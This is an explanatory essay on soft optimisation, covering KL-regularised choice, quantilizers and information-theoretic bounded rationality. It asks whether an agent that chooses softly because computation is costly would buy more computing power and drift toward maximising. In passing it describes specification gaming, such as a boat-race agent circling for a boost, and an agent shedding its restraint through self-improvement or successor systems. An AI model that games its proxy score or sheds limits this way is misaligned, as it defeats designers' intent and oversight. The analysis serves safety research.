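# Would an agent that chooses softly because thinking is costly buy more computing power and become a maximiser?

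## What does it mean for an agent to choose softly, and what is its temperature?

In the standard picture from decision theory, a rational agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, takes the option with the highest expected score. Each option can lead to several outcomes, each with its own score, and the option's expected score is the average of those scores weighted by the probability of each outcome. Economists call the score utility, while engineers who train software by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, call it reward. An agent that always chooses this way is a maximiser.

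A soft agent favours higher scores, as a maximiser does, but it starts from some default way of acting and moves only so far from it. The wiki article *Mild optimization*, which comes out of the AI safety literature, gives the example of a machine told to paint one car pink. A soft agent paints the car and stops. A maximiser may well go on, even if its score is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, because it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. Painting more cars might raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999, and that probability could always rise further. The article lists thirteen other names for the softer behaviour, from "regularized optimization" to "optimehzation", which suggests that people have used the concept loosely. The concept does have a precise version, which requires a default and a measure of the distance from it.

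### The base policy and the cost of leaving it

The default is the base policy, Q, which gives the probability that the agent would choose each option before it deliberates. Q can also describe the behaviour of someone else, such as a person the designers trust. After deliberating, the agent has a new list of probabilities, P, and it makes its choice by drawing at random from P.

KL divergence, which takes its initials from the statisticians Kullback and Leibler, measures how far P has moved from Q:

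KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all the options x, and the natural logarithm ln gives the result in units called nats. If P and Q are identical, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the divergence is 0. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) interprets the divergence in terms of an observer who watches the agent act and wonders whether P or Q is producing the actions. If P is producing them, the divergence is the average amount of evidence for P that the observer collects.

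For a similar increase in probability, the divergence is especially large when the option is rare under Q. Raising an option from probability 0.50 to 0.51, and shrinking the others in proportion, gives a divergence of about 0.0002 nats. Raising one from one in a million to 0.01 gives about 0.08 nats, roughly four hundred times as much. If Q gives an option zero probability, any chance of taking it makes the divergence infinite, so the agent never takes it.

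An agent that chooses softly in the precise sense picks P to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[U] − (1/β) · KL(P‖Q)

E[U] is the expected score under P. β is the inverse temperature, and 1/β is the temperature, the amount of score the agent gives up per nat of divergence. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, call the whole expression the free energy and describe the inverse temperature as an exchange rate between information and utility. The vocabulary comes from physics, where a gas spreads over many states when hot and settles into the few with the lowest energy when cold. The symbols vary between papers. Ortega and colleagues write α for the inverse temperature, while much of the work on language models uses β for the coefficient of the KL term, which is the temperature itself.

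One list of probabilities makes the free energy as large as it can be:

P(x) = Q(x) · exp(βU(x)) / Z

Z is the sum of Q(x)·exp(βU(x)) over all the options, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets it out for the training of language models. If P is already the best list of probabilities, moving a little probability from one option to another can't improve it. So adding a little probability must bring the same gain for every option. For option x, the gain per unit of probability is U(x) − (1/β)·(ln(P(x)/Q(x)) + 1). Setting this equal to a constant and rearranging gives ln P(x) as ln Q(x) + βU(x) plus another constant, which is the exponential rule.

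At β = 0 the exponential factor is 1 for every option, so the agent follows its base policy. As β grows, the agent chooses less softly, and in the limit of infinite β it is a maximiser that puts all the probability on the top-scoring option among those with nonzero probability under Q.

If Q gives all options equal probability, the rule becomes the softmax, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. This choice of Q is not neutral, even when all options have the same score. Pitis imagines a language model with eleven candidate answers of equal score, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax gives about 91% of the probability to the meaning that has ten wordings. A base policy that gave half its probability to each meaning would avoid this.

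### Two plans

Suppose an agent has two plans. The ordinary plan has base probability 0.99 and score 0. The rare plan has base probability 0.01 and score 1. The exponential rule leaves the ordinary plan's weight at 0.99, since exp(0) is 1, and multiplies the rare plan's weight by exp(β). Hence

P(rare) = 0.01·exp(β) / (0.99 + 0.01·exp(β))

At β = 2, exp(β) is about 7.39, the two weights are 0.99 and 0.0739, and the agent takes the rare plan about 7% of the time. The same sum for other values gives:

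| β | Temperature (1/β) | Probability of the rare plan | KL divergence from Q, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.56 |
| infinite | 0 | 100% | 4.61 |

As β rises, the agent switches quickly from the ordinary plan to the rare one. The odds of choosing the rare plan are 1 to 99 at β = 0, each extra unit of β multiplies them by about 2.7, and they are even at β ≈ 4.6. An agent at β = 2 nearly always chooses the ordinary plan and an agent at β = 10 almost never does, though both have the same options, scores and default.

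The agent at β = 5 can do no better than taking the rare plan 60% of the time. If it stays with its base policy, its expected score is 0.01 and there is no penalty for divergence, so its total is 0.01. If it always takes the rare plan, its score of 1 minus a penalty of 4.61/5 leaves about 0.08. At 60%, its expected score of 0.6 minus a penalty of 2.09/5 leaves about 0.18.

Multiplying every score by a number k changes the exponent to β·k·U, which is what the agent would have with the old scores and an inverse temperature of kβ. An agent at β = 2 that faces scores of 0 and 5 takes the rare plan 99.6% of the time, just like the agent at β = 10 with scores of 0 and 1. Changing the unit from dollars to cents, with β held fixed, has the same effect as multiplying β by a hundred. (Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the agent's choices, because the constant cancels against Z.) Pitis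 concludes that choices reveal only the product of inverse temperature and score scale, and that any claim about the "right" temperature is empty until someone fixes the scale. Raising the stakes therefore makes an agent choose less softly, just as lowering its temperature does.

### The quantilizer

The simplest soft chooser is a quantilizer, which uses no exponentials. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top ones that together hold a fraction q of the probability under a base policy Q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to Q. If Q comes from human demonstrations of a task, a 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the best 10% of the demonstrations (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). Jessica Taylor devised the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. MIRI's announcement,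 *New paper* (2015), suggests weighting actions by default according to how likely a human is to perform them, so that the quantilizer behaves like a compromise between a human and a maximiser. With q = 1 the quantilizer follows Q, and as q shrinks towards 0 its choice approaches the best option to which Q gives any probability.

In the two-plan example, the top tenth of the base policy's probability consists of the rare plan's entire 0.01 and 0.09 from the ordinary plan. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore takes the rare plan 10% of the time. At q = 0.5 it takes the rare plan 2% of the time, and at q = 0.01 it always does. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under Q. The same limit applies to average harm, so if actions do some hidden harm, a 0.1-quantilizer does on average at most ten times as much as the base policy would.

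A quantilizer uses the options' scores only to rank them. If the rare plan's score rises from 1 to 1,000, the 0.1-quantilizer still takes it 10% of the time, while the exponential chooser at β = 2 goes from taking it 7% of the time to taking it almost always. A quantilizer therefore avoids the trouble with units, but it also ignores how much better one option is than another.

Satisficing means accepting any option that meets a threshold. It resembles soft choice but lacks its essential feature, a default that makes the agent favour ordinary plans. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 may accept a plan that reaches 0.95 by ordinary means or one that reaches 0.99999999 by drastic means.

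### Why anyone would want softness

An agent that accepts a lower score than it could get seems to need a justification. The usual one is that the score is a proxy for what the designers want, and a proxy can fail at the extremes. Carey lists some well-known failures. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners kept going round in a small circle to hit the same boost, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that researchers had evolved to walk fast grew long legs and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed.

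*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example of the mechanism. A text generator has three possible outputs, with base probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy would look good in a test on typical outputs, because it ranks the 0.9 output above the 0.6 one and the output it overrates is rare. Under the exponential rule, some pressure helps, raising the average true quality from 0.74 at β = 0 to about 0.86 at β = 30. Much more pressure is worse than none, since the average falls to 0.55 at β = 200 and to 0.4 for the maximiser. The values of β are large because the proxy's scores lie only hundredths apart.

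Language models show the same rise and fall. In a 2023 experiment that Cohen and colleagues describe, Gao, Schulman and Hilton built one reward to stand in for the true one, and a simpler proxy that agreed with it closely on the base policy's behaviour. They then optimised for the proxy and used KL divergence to measure how far the policy had moved from the base policy. The "true" reward rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the effect also appears when a model merely writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

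*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent with a fixed, slightly wrong objective over outcomes tends towards catastrophe. In their example, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, useless and harmless, but one with superhuman skill and an arbitrary objective rearranges the world beyond recognition. They also prove that the right amount of constraint on the agent's capability both averts the catastrophe and yields valuable results. This supports softness indirectly, because they constrain capability rather than distance from a default, and one of their conditions is that simple or random behaviour is safe.

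An agent that chooses softly by staying close to a default forgoes the best plans along with the worst. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty is a "last-resort hedge", which bounds the damage a bad proxy can do without improving the proxy. Repairing the proxy is better when that is possible.

### Two reasons for one formula

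The case for softness so far doesn't depend on the agent being short of time or computing power, but Ortega and colleagues derive the exponential rule from that shortage. They compare the agent to someone looking for the longest straw in an enormous, disordered pile. Measuring every straw is infeasible, so it makes sense to pull out straws at random until one is long enough. On this account, the KL term represents the effort of search. The score may be correct, but the agent falls short of the maximum because thinking takes time and computing power.

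The other explanation for choosing softly is distrust of the proxy score. The agent could easily find the top-scoring option, but it or its designer doubts that the score means much so far from familiar behaviour. The inverse temperature (or the quantilizer's q) then represents how much trust to place in the score.

An observer cannot tell from the choices alone which explanation is true, because an agent that finds thinking costly and a distrustful one take the rare plan equally often if they have the same Q, U and β. The exponential rule doesn't identify the explanation either, since it can be derived in several ways. Pitis gathers derivations from the theory of choice, noisy judgement, information theory and costly attention, and adds one of his own, but none of them determines β.

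The reason an agent chooses softly matters when it can change its own circumstances, by buying processors, improving its code or building another system to act after it. If β is 2 only because deliberation takes a lot of computation, then making deliberation easier raises β, and the probability of the rare plan rises from 7% towards certainty even though the agent's goal hasn't changed. If β is 2 because the proxy may be wrong, faster processors don't help, because they don't make the proxy more accurate. It is much less clear that the agent would see a reason to keep its restraint, or to pass it on to whatever it builds.

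## Why would costly computation make an agent choose softly?

Someone with savings to invest can read about funds, ask at the bank and compare fees, but the money earns nothing in the meantime. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, use this example to introduce an agent that has to weigh a better choice against the effort of finding it. The economist Herbert Simon had argued more generally in the 1950s that people with limited time and attention settle for a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. He called this condition bounded rationality, and the term is still used.

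Ortega and Braun formalised the idea by measuring the effort of thinking in units of information. They developed the theory, known as information-theoretic bounded rationality, between 2011 and 2013, and Ortega and colleagues gathered it into one account in 2015. Its main result is that an agent that counts this effort against the utility it gains follows the exponential rule, P(x) = Q(x)·exp(βU(x))/Z. Some steps in the derivation are much better justified than others.

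### Thinking as a random search

The derivation begins with the search through the pile of straws. Let B be the set of options that the agent might draw, and let A be the smaller set that it would accept. Each draw lands in A with probability Pr(A|B), which is the share of B's probability that lies in A. If the draws are independent, the expected number of them before the first success is

1 / Pr(A|B)

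When one straw in a hundred is long enough, the agent measures a hundred on average to find one. The set it draws from, B, reflects what it already knows. If it knows that the long straws lie on the left and draws only from there, the straws that are long enough, A, make up a larger share of B, and the search gets shorter.

Ortega and colleagues then look for a function that measures the cost of narrowing B down to A. They impose these conditions:

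1. The cost depends only on the probability Pr(A|B), and varies continuously with it.
2. Costs add up over stages. Narrowing a large set to a small one costs the same in one step as it does by way of a set of intermediate size.
3. The less probable the target, the higher the cost.

Only a logarithm satisfies all of them. Suppose that the agent narrows its options to a half, and then narrows that half to a half. The result has probability 1/4, and by the second condition it costs twice as much as a single halving. Three halvings reach probability 1/8 and cost three times as much. In general the cost f has to satisfy f(pq) = f(p) + f(q), and the only continuous functions that do so and fall as p rises are positive multiples of −ln p. Writing the multiple as 1/β gives

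cost = −(1/β) · ln Pr(A|B) = (1/β) · ln(expected draws)

A target with probability 1 in 100 therefore takes 4.61 nats of effort, and each nat subtracts 1/β from the agent's utility. A target with probability 1 in 10,000 takes 9.21 nats, which is only twice as much, although it needs a hundred times as many draws. This result depends mostly on the additivity condition, which is an assumption about how to count effort rather than a finding from measuring computers.

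Ortega and Braun (2012) also argue from physics in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. In their example, a piston pushes a single gas molecule into a fraction p of a box's volume at constant temperature T. This takes −kT·ln p of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so confining the molecule more tightly takes more work. Since every thinking machine is a physical system, they conclude that its changes of state must have a cost of the same form. They extend the formula to coins, doors and trains, each with a larger conversion factor than the molecule's.

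The argument holds for the gas but is doubtful for the door. Someone who wants a door shut pushes it once, and only if it is open. If the door is already shut with probability p, the average work is proportional to 1 − p, not to −ln p. Physics sets a minimum amount of work for processing information, but the work a particular machine does may follow a quite different formula.

### From the logarithm to the free energy

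The search so far has a fixed target, whereas a soft agent may accept any option, some more readily than others. Let a(x) be the probability that the agent accepts option x once it has drawn it from the base policy Q. The options that it ends up choosing then have probabilities P(x) proportional to Q(x)·a(x). Taking logarithms and averaging over P splits the effort of the search into two parts:

ln(expected draws) = Σ P(x) · ln(1/a(x)) + KL(P‖Q)

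The sum is the agent's average reluctance to accept the options it finally takes. The other part is the KL divergence from the base policy, which arises without anyone adding it.

Ortega and colleagues now define the utility of an option by how readily the agent accepts it. They set U(x) equal to a constant U* minus (1/β)·ln(1/a(x)), so that an option which the agent always accepts has the highest possible utility, U*. Substituting this into the equation gives

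(1/β) · ln(expected draws) = U* − ( E[U] − (1/β) · KL(P‖Q) )

The expression in the large brackets is the free energy, and the search produces the probabilities P that make it as large as possible.

This derivation infers utility from behaviour, much as economists infer a shopper's preferences from what the shopper buys. An artificial agent usually starts with a score from its designers and has to decide how to act on it. The derivation doesn't show that such an agent should accept options with exactly these probabilities. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) instead treats scores and probabilities as separate from the start, and derives what an agent should do under a limit on KL divergence. The answer is again the exponential rule. The rule is therefore justified if KL divergence is the right measure of effort,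 so the argument depends mainly on whether it is.

### A search that produces the exponential rule

Ortega and colleagues describe a simple procedure, the rejection sampler, that an agent could run to choose in this way. The agent draws an option from Q, looks up its score, and accepts it with probability

exp( β · (U(x) − U*) )

The agent draws an option x from Q and accepts it with probability exp(βU(x))/exp(βU*), where U* is at least as high as the best score available. If it rejects x, it draws again. Each draw therefore produces and accepts x with probability Q(x)·exp(βU(x))/exp(βU*), which is proportional to the exponential rule, so the accepted options follow the rule exactly. Summing over all options, a draw succeeds with probability Z/exp(βU*), where Z is the sum of Q(x)·exp(βU(x)). The expected number of draws is therefore exp(βU*)/Z.

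In the example with two plans, the best score is 1. With U* = 1 the agent always accepts the rare plan when it turns up, and becomes pickier about the ordinary plan as β rises:

| β | Chance of accepting the ordinary plan when drawn | Expected draws | Logarithm of the draws | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 7 | 1.94 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 60 | 4.09 | 2.09 |
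| 10 | 0.005% | 99.6 | 4.60 | 4.56 |
| infinite | 0% | 100 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

The number of draws levels off at 100, because the rare plan turns up once in a hundred draws however picky the agent is. The last two columns match only at the ends. At β = 2 the agent rejects the ordinary plan more than six out of every seven times it draws it, but still ends up choosing it 93% of the time. It makes seven draws, yet its final probabilities are only 0.08 nats from the ones it started with. So the KL divergence understates the work this sampler does, especially when the agent is soft.

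The agent also needs to know the best available score, U*. If it guesses 2 when the best score is 1, each option's chance of being accepted falls by a factor of exp(β), and at β = 5 the expected number of draws rises from 60 to about 8,900. If it guesses too low, it accepts every option that scores above its guess with the same probability, so it no longer follows the rule.

Splitting the options more finely doesn't lengthen the search. If the ordinary plan turns out to be a thousand slightly different plans with the same score and the same total probability, the search takes as long as before. A maximiser that checks every option would have to check all thousand plans instead of one.

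The agent can also make its draws at the same time, since each test depends on only one option. At β = 5, a batch of 274 simultaneous draws contains at least one acceptable option 99% of the time. Extra processors shorten the wait, but they don't reduce the total number of draws needed.

A better base policy reduces the number of draws needed. If experience raises the base probability of the rare plan from 0.01 to 0.1, the expected number of draws at β = 5 falls from 60 to about 9, and the agent takes the rare plan 94% of the time instead of 60%. Gottwald and Braun study this effect in a simulated task with twenty situations, some more common than others, each with one correct response. They prove that the best base policy for a decision-maker is its own average behaviour over all the situations. A decision-maker with this base policy needs less information processing to reach a given score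 than one with a uniform base policy. When processing is very scarce, the best base policy covers only the responses to the most common situations.

An agent that chooses softly because thinking is costly has a reason to revise its base policy Q whenever it learns something. That policy is a habit that saves effort, and it need not be safe or trustworthy.

### One million policies

Ortega and colleagues simulated the search at a larger scale, with one million policies, or complete plans of action, to choose from. They squared a million evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 and randomly assigned the results to the policies as scores. The agent had no prior knowledge, so Q was uniform, and they set U* to 1. They ran the search 300 times for each value of β and recorded the chosen policy's score and the number of policies inspected.

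The number of inspections grew roughly in proportion to β, while the score rose by less and less. The averages can be worked out with a formula. At β = 0 the agent takes the first policy it draws and scores 0.33 on average. At β = 10 it inspects about 19 policies and scores 0.89. At β = 100 it inspects about 199, roughly ten times as many, and scores 0.99, which is only 0.10 higher. Ortega and colleagues note that the total number of policies doesn't matter as long as the scores have the same spread, so with ten million policies the agent would score as well with the same number of inspections, while a maximiser would have to inspect all ten million.

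The number of draws doesn't always grow in proportion to β. In the example with two plans, it stops at 100. The growth depends on how much of the base policy's probability lies close to the top score. In the simulation, policies are spread almost evenly just below a score of 1, so doubling β halves the width of the band that the agent readily accepts and doubles the number of draws. If good options were scarcer near the top, the same increase in β would require more draws.

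### A price, a cap or an interruption

The theory uses one number, β, to represent all the limits on an agent's thinking, and people who use the theory don't all mean the same thing by β.

β can stand for a price. The agent may buy as much processing as it likes at 1/β units of score per nat. In their 2011 paper Ortega and Braun say that the price depends on the physical system that does the processing, and this fits a computer program that pays for its processor time. When the stakes rise, an agent that faces a price does more thinking, because each nat now brings in more.

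β can also be the by-product of a cap. In Gottwald and Braun (2018), *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, the agent maximises its expected score on condition that the KL divergence stays below a fixed limit. β then comes out of the mathematics as the value at which the agent just uses up its allowance. Their 2019 paper shows that this problem has the same solution as the one with a price, and also the same solution as minimising effort subject to a required score. They compare the cap to an author improving an article until the deadline, and the required score to a pupil who does just enough work to pass.

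The equivalence between a price and a cap holds only while the scores stay fixed. In the example with two plans, suppose the scores are multiplied by five. An agent that faces a price keeps its β at 2 and now takes the rare plan almost always. An agent with a cap of 0.08 nats still takes the rare plan 7% of the time, and its β falls from 2 to 0.4. A cap on each decision therefore makes an agent insensitive to the stakes, unlike a price.

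A cap on average processing over many decisions lies in between. Gottwald and Braun (2018) use an average of this kind, which lets the agent process less on trivial decisions and more on important ones. If one decision suddenly matters much more than the rest, the agent can shift a large part of its allowance there, and it will then search that decision's options much harder than before.

Ortega and colleagues prefer a different account in their 2015 paper. Their agent pursues only U and runs out of resources at a moment it doesn't foresee, when it has to commit to whatever it has found. It neither subtracts a cost for thinking nor keeps within a cap. They reject the idea that the agent weighs the score against its thinking costs, because that weighing is a further problem that itself takes thought. An outside observer can describe the result as the best choice for an agent that maximises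 U minus a cost, but the agent itself doesn't use that cost in choosing.

In the formal version, nature secretly picks one cost function from a set. The agent computes a series of answers, starting with those that cost least, and stops at the answer for the cost function that nature picked. Computer scientists call such a procedure an anytime algorithm because it has an answer ready whenever someone stops it. Gottwald and Braun (2019) add some support by proving that, as β rises, the choices under the exponential rule form a path along which the agent becomes steadily more certain, by every measure of cost that their framework allows. An agent could in principle move along this path and be stopped anywhere on it.

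The rejection sampler doesn't behave like this, however. It has no answer until it accepts one, and its acceptance rule uses β, so the agent has to know β before it starts. A searcher that is interrupted without warning would more naturally keep the best option it has found so far, and that procedure doesn't produce the exponential rule.

The agent's aim differs greatly depending on which account is right. An agent that knows and weighs the cost of thinking prefers its soft choice to a harder one that costs more. The interrupted agent has no such preference. By its own standard it is a maximiser that ran out of time, and only an outside observer would call its choice soft.

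### The draws and their logarithm

In all of these accounts, the cost of thinking is the KL divergence, which grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. A real computing bill grows in proportion to that number. Going from one draw to two adds 0.69 nats, and so does going from one million to two million, though the second increase uses a million times as much processor time.

The difference is greatest for very rare options. The agent in the example takes the rare plan half the time at β ≈ 4.6. If the plan's base probability were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the agent would take it half the time at β ≈ 13.8. A plan ten thousand times as rare thus requires a β only three times as high. Suppose instead that the agent loses a fixed amount of score for every draw. Finding the plan takes a hundred draws on average in the first case and a million in the second, so searching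 is worthwhile only if the loss per draw is below 0.01 or 0.000001 respectively, a ten-thousandfold difference. The logarithm therefore makes rare plans seem much easier to find than they would be by random search.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, tried to count draws directly. They consider an agent that makes β draws and takes the best, and prove that the difference between its choices and those of the exponential rule shrinks exponentially as β grows. They therefore interpret β as the number of samples. But the proof relies on both agents almost always taking the best option once β is large, so the two agree only where neither still chooses softly. At β = 10, the exponential rule takes the rare plan 99.6% of the time, while the best of ten draws is the rare plan only 9.6% of the time. Reaching 99% takes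 about 460 draws. The interpretation also has a problem with units, because multiplying all the scores by five changes how the exponential rule chooses but doesn't change which of ten draws is best.

In 2018 Gottwald and Braun gave a more modest justification. They argue that any resource an agent uses to make a decision must increase with the amount of information processed, so KL divergence can stand in for all such resources. We can then tell which of two decisions took more effort, but an agent considering whether to buy processors also needs to know how much more, and KL divergence doesn't measure that.

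Their 2019 paper goes furthest towards basing the cost of a decision on computation. It defines an elementary computation as a small transfer of probability from a less likely option to a more likely one, so that a decision is a long series of such transfers. If the base policy Q isn't uniform, the options are compared by their probabilities relative to Q. Any function that increases with every such transfer can serve as a cost function, but Gottwald and Braun prove that KL divergence is the only one, up to a constant factor, for which the costs of the stages always add up exactly to the cost of the whole decision. With the other members of a large family of cost functions, deciding in stages costs the same or less than deciding all at once.

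Searching in stages can take far fewer steps, as a library catalogue shows. Someone looking for one title among a million unsorted cards may have to look at all of them. If the cards are sorted, each comparison with the middle card rules out half of those that remain, so twenty comparisons are enough. The unsorted search takes roughly as many steps as there are draws, and the sorted search takes roughly the logarithm of that number. Gottwald and Braun suggest that KL divergence may be the minimum computation a decision requires, however well the search is organised. They offer this as an intuition and leave what a proof would require as an open question. If they are right, the exponential rule describes an agent whose search is already as well organised as it could be, and an agent searching a disordered pile of straws needs far more computation than the rule implies.

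Even in this framework, the elementary computations are changes in probabilities, and the theory doesn't translate them into steps on a machine. But Gottwald and Braun connect the theory to working algorithms, in which the resource may be the time allowed for gathering evidence, the number of random samples, or the number of times a program simulates the future before it acts. Each of these fits the general definition of a limited decision-maker, but its cost function need not be KL divergence.

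In one case β does count something concrete. They show that Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating beliefs on evidence, is an instance of the exponential rule. Q is the prior belief, the score of a hypothesis is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to each observation, and β is the number of observations. But the scarce resource here is evidence, which a faster processor doesn't supply. Ortega and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the exact relationship between information costs and time or memory was unknown.

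*A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, extends the trade-off beyond the choice of actions. In its model, an agent balances utility against the cognitive cost of moving away from its prior beliefs and habits. Hyland uses the model to explain curiosity, confirmation bias and motivated reasoning, and extends it to several interacting agents. There is no particular reason to expect that buying more processors would reduce the cost of changing one's mind, which is different from the cost of processor time.

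## How much does such an agent gain from cheaper or more computation?

An agent that pays for its thinking gains in two ways when the price falls. The thinking it already does costs less, and it can afford to do more. Let λ be the price of one nat, so that λ = 1/β, and let F be the free energy of an agent that chooses as well as it can at that price:

F(λ) = the largest possible value of E[U] − λ · KL(P‖Q)

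Suppose the price falls from 0.2 to 0.19. If the agent leaves its choice probabilities alone, its expected score stays the same and its bill shrinks by 0.01 for every nat it buys. Choosing afresh at the new price may help a little more, but for a small fall it adds almost nothing, because the old probabilities were the best ones at the old price and small moves away from an optimum hardly matter. The gain from a small fall is therefore the saving on the current bill:

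dF/dλ = −KL(P‖Q)

Economists call a result of this kind an envelope theorem. KL divergence is never negative, so a lower price never makes the agent worse off. For the agent with two plans, the figures are:

| β | Price per nat (λ) | Expected score | Bill (λ · KL) | Net value (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
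| 10 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| infinite | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Between β = 5 and β = 10, the price per nat falls by 0.1 and the agent's use of computation rises from 2.09 to 4.56 nats. By the formula, the gain should lie between 0.21 and 0.46, and in the table it is 0.36. At β = 10 the agent already takes the rare plan 99.6% of the time, yet it would still gain 0.46 if thinking became free. Its choices would barely change, so nearly all of that gain would be the saved cost of thinking.

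Ortega and colleagues call F the certainty-equivalent, the guaranteed score that the agent would accept instead of making the decision. By this measure, an agent about to face the two plans at β = 2 should give up as much as 0.51 in score to face them at β = 10 instead. Ortega and Braun extend the idea to a series of decisions, each with its own inverse temperature. The certainty-equivalent of a later decision is part of the score of the earlier choices that lead to it, so if thinking will be easier tomorrow, some of today's options are already more attractive.

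### One more nat

An agent may have a fixed limit on thinking instead of a penalty for each unit of it. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) starts with a cap on KL divergence and rewrites it as a penalty of 1/β per nat. So 1/β is also what the agent would gain per extra nat if the cap were raised slightly.

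To see why, suppose β rises a little. Under the exponential rule each option gains or loses probability at the rate P(x)·(U(x) − E[U]), so options that score above the average gain at the expense of the rest. Multiplying by U(x) and adding up gives the change in the expected score:

dE[U]/dβ = Var(U)

As β increases, the expected score rises at the rate Var(U), the variance of the score under P, which is the average squared distance from its mean. The KL divergence rises at the rate β·Var(U). At the margin, each extra nat therefore adds 1/β units of expected score.

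In the example the variance is 0.06 at β = 2, 0.24 at β = 5 and 0.004 at β = 10, so the expected score climbs fastest with β when the agent is close to undecided between the plans. An agent with an allowance of 0.08 nats, which puts it at β = 2, gains score at a rate of 0.5 per extra nat. The rate falls to 0.2 at 2.09 nats (β = 5) and 0.1 at 4.56 nats (β = 10). Beyond 4.61 nats the agent always takes the rare plan and gains nothing from a larger allowance.

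Leibfried and Braun (2016), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*, found that a tighter limit on information processing can help. When they trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, penalising information processing prevented overfitting, in which a network learns the quirks of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. This doesn't contradict the envelope theorem, which is about gains in the score that the agent optimises. Here that score is based on the training examples, and is only a stand-in for accuracy on new ones.

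### Paying for each draw

Processors charge for operations, and a price per nat doesn't say what a search will cost. Suppose instead that the scores of the options drawn from the base policy lie evenly between 0 and 1, and that drawing and scoring one option costs c. The agent keeps drawing until it finds an option in the top fraction q. This takes 1/q draws on average and costs c/q. The option it finds scores 1 − q/2 on average, halfway between the cut-off and the top. The agent is left with

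1 − q/2 − c/q

A smaller q brings a better option and a longer search. The two effects balance when c/q² = 1/2, which gives

q = √(2c), with a net value of 1 − √(2c)

No other stopping rule does better. If the agent already has an option with score s, the next draw beats it with probability 1 − s, and when it does, the average improvement is (1 − s)/2. The expected gain from another draw is therefore (1 − s)²/2, which exceeds the cost c as long as s is below 1 − √(2c), the same cut-off as before.

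The agent ends up choosing like a quantilizer, although it trusts its score completely. It settles for the top 10% only because looking for the top 1% would cost more than it brings in. When the price changes, so does q:

| Price per draw (c) | Best q | Average number of draws | Spent on draws | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
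| 0.0000005 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.999 |

When the price per draw falls a hundredfold, the agent makes ten times as many draws and pays a tenth as much in total. A fall from 0.005 to 0.00005 is worth 0.09 units of score per decision. If the faster processors needed for this cost 5 units of score, the agent recovers the cost after 56 decisions. A second hundredfold cut is worth only 0.009 per decision, so the agent needs 556 decisions to recover the same cost.

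An agent that follows the exponential rule also hardens as draws get cheaper. With evenly spread scores, the rejection sampler needs about β draws and finds an option that scores about 1 − 1/β. The net value is then 1 − 1/β − cβ, which is highest at

β = 1/√c, with a net value of 1 − 2√c

Reducing the penalty per draw, c, by a factor of 100, from 0.005 to 0.00005, raises the best inverse temperature, β, about tenfold, from about 14 to about 141.

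The net values are 0.86 and 0.986, both lower than with the cut-off, because the sampler sometimes rejects a very good option and sometimes accepts a worse one. Drawing a fixed number of options and keeping the best, as some systems built on language models do, gives almost exactly the same result as the exponential rule. An agent charged per draw therefore has a reason to replace the exponential rule with a cut-off. The exponential rule is best only if the charge is proportional to the KL divergence.

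### Limits on the gain

In the model with evenly spread scores, the agent can't gain much because no option scores more than 1. If each draw subtracts 0.005 from the payoff, unlimited draws with no deduction would add only 0.10 per decision, and reducing the deduction a hundredfold would already add 0.09. In Ortega and colleagues' simulation with a million policies, the 180 extra inspections between β = 10 and β = 100 were worth making only if each subtracted less than about 0.0006 from the payoff.

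If scores have no upper limit, the gains from cheaper draws can keep growing. Suppose scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, so that options scoring at least 0.23 higher are ten times as rare, however high the score already is. With the best cut-off, the agent makes 0.1/c draws on average and gets a net value of 0.1·ln(0.1/c). At a price of 0.005 per draw it makes 20 draws and nets 0.30, and at 0.00005 it makes 2,000 draws and nets 0.76. It spends 0.1 in total on draws in both cases, because it puts everything it saves into more draws. Every further tenfold cut in price adds another 0.23.

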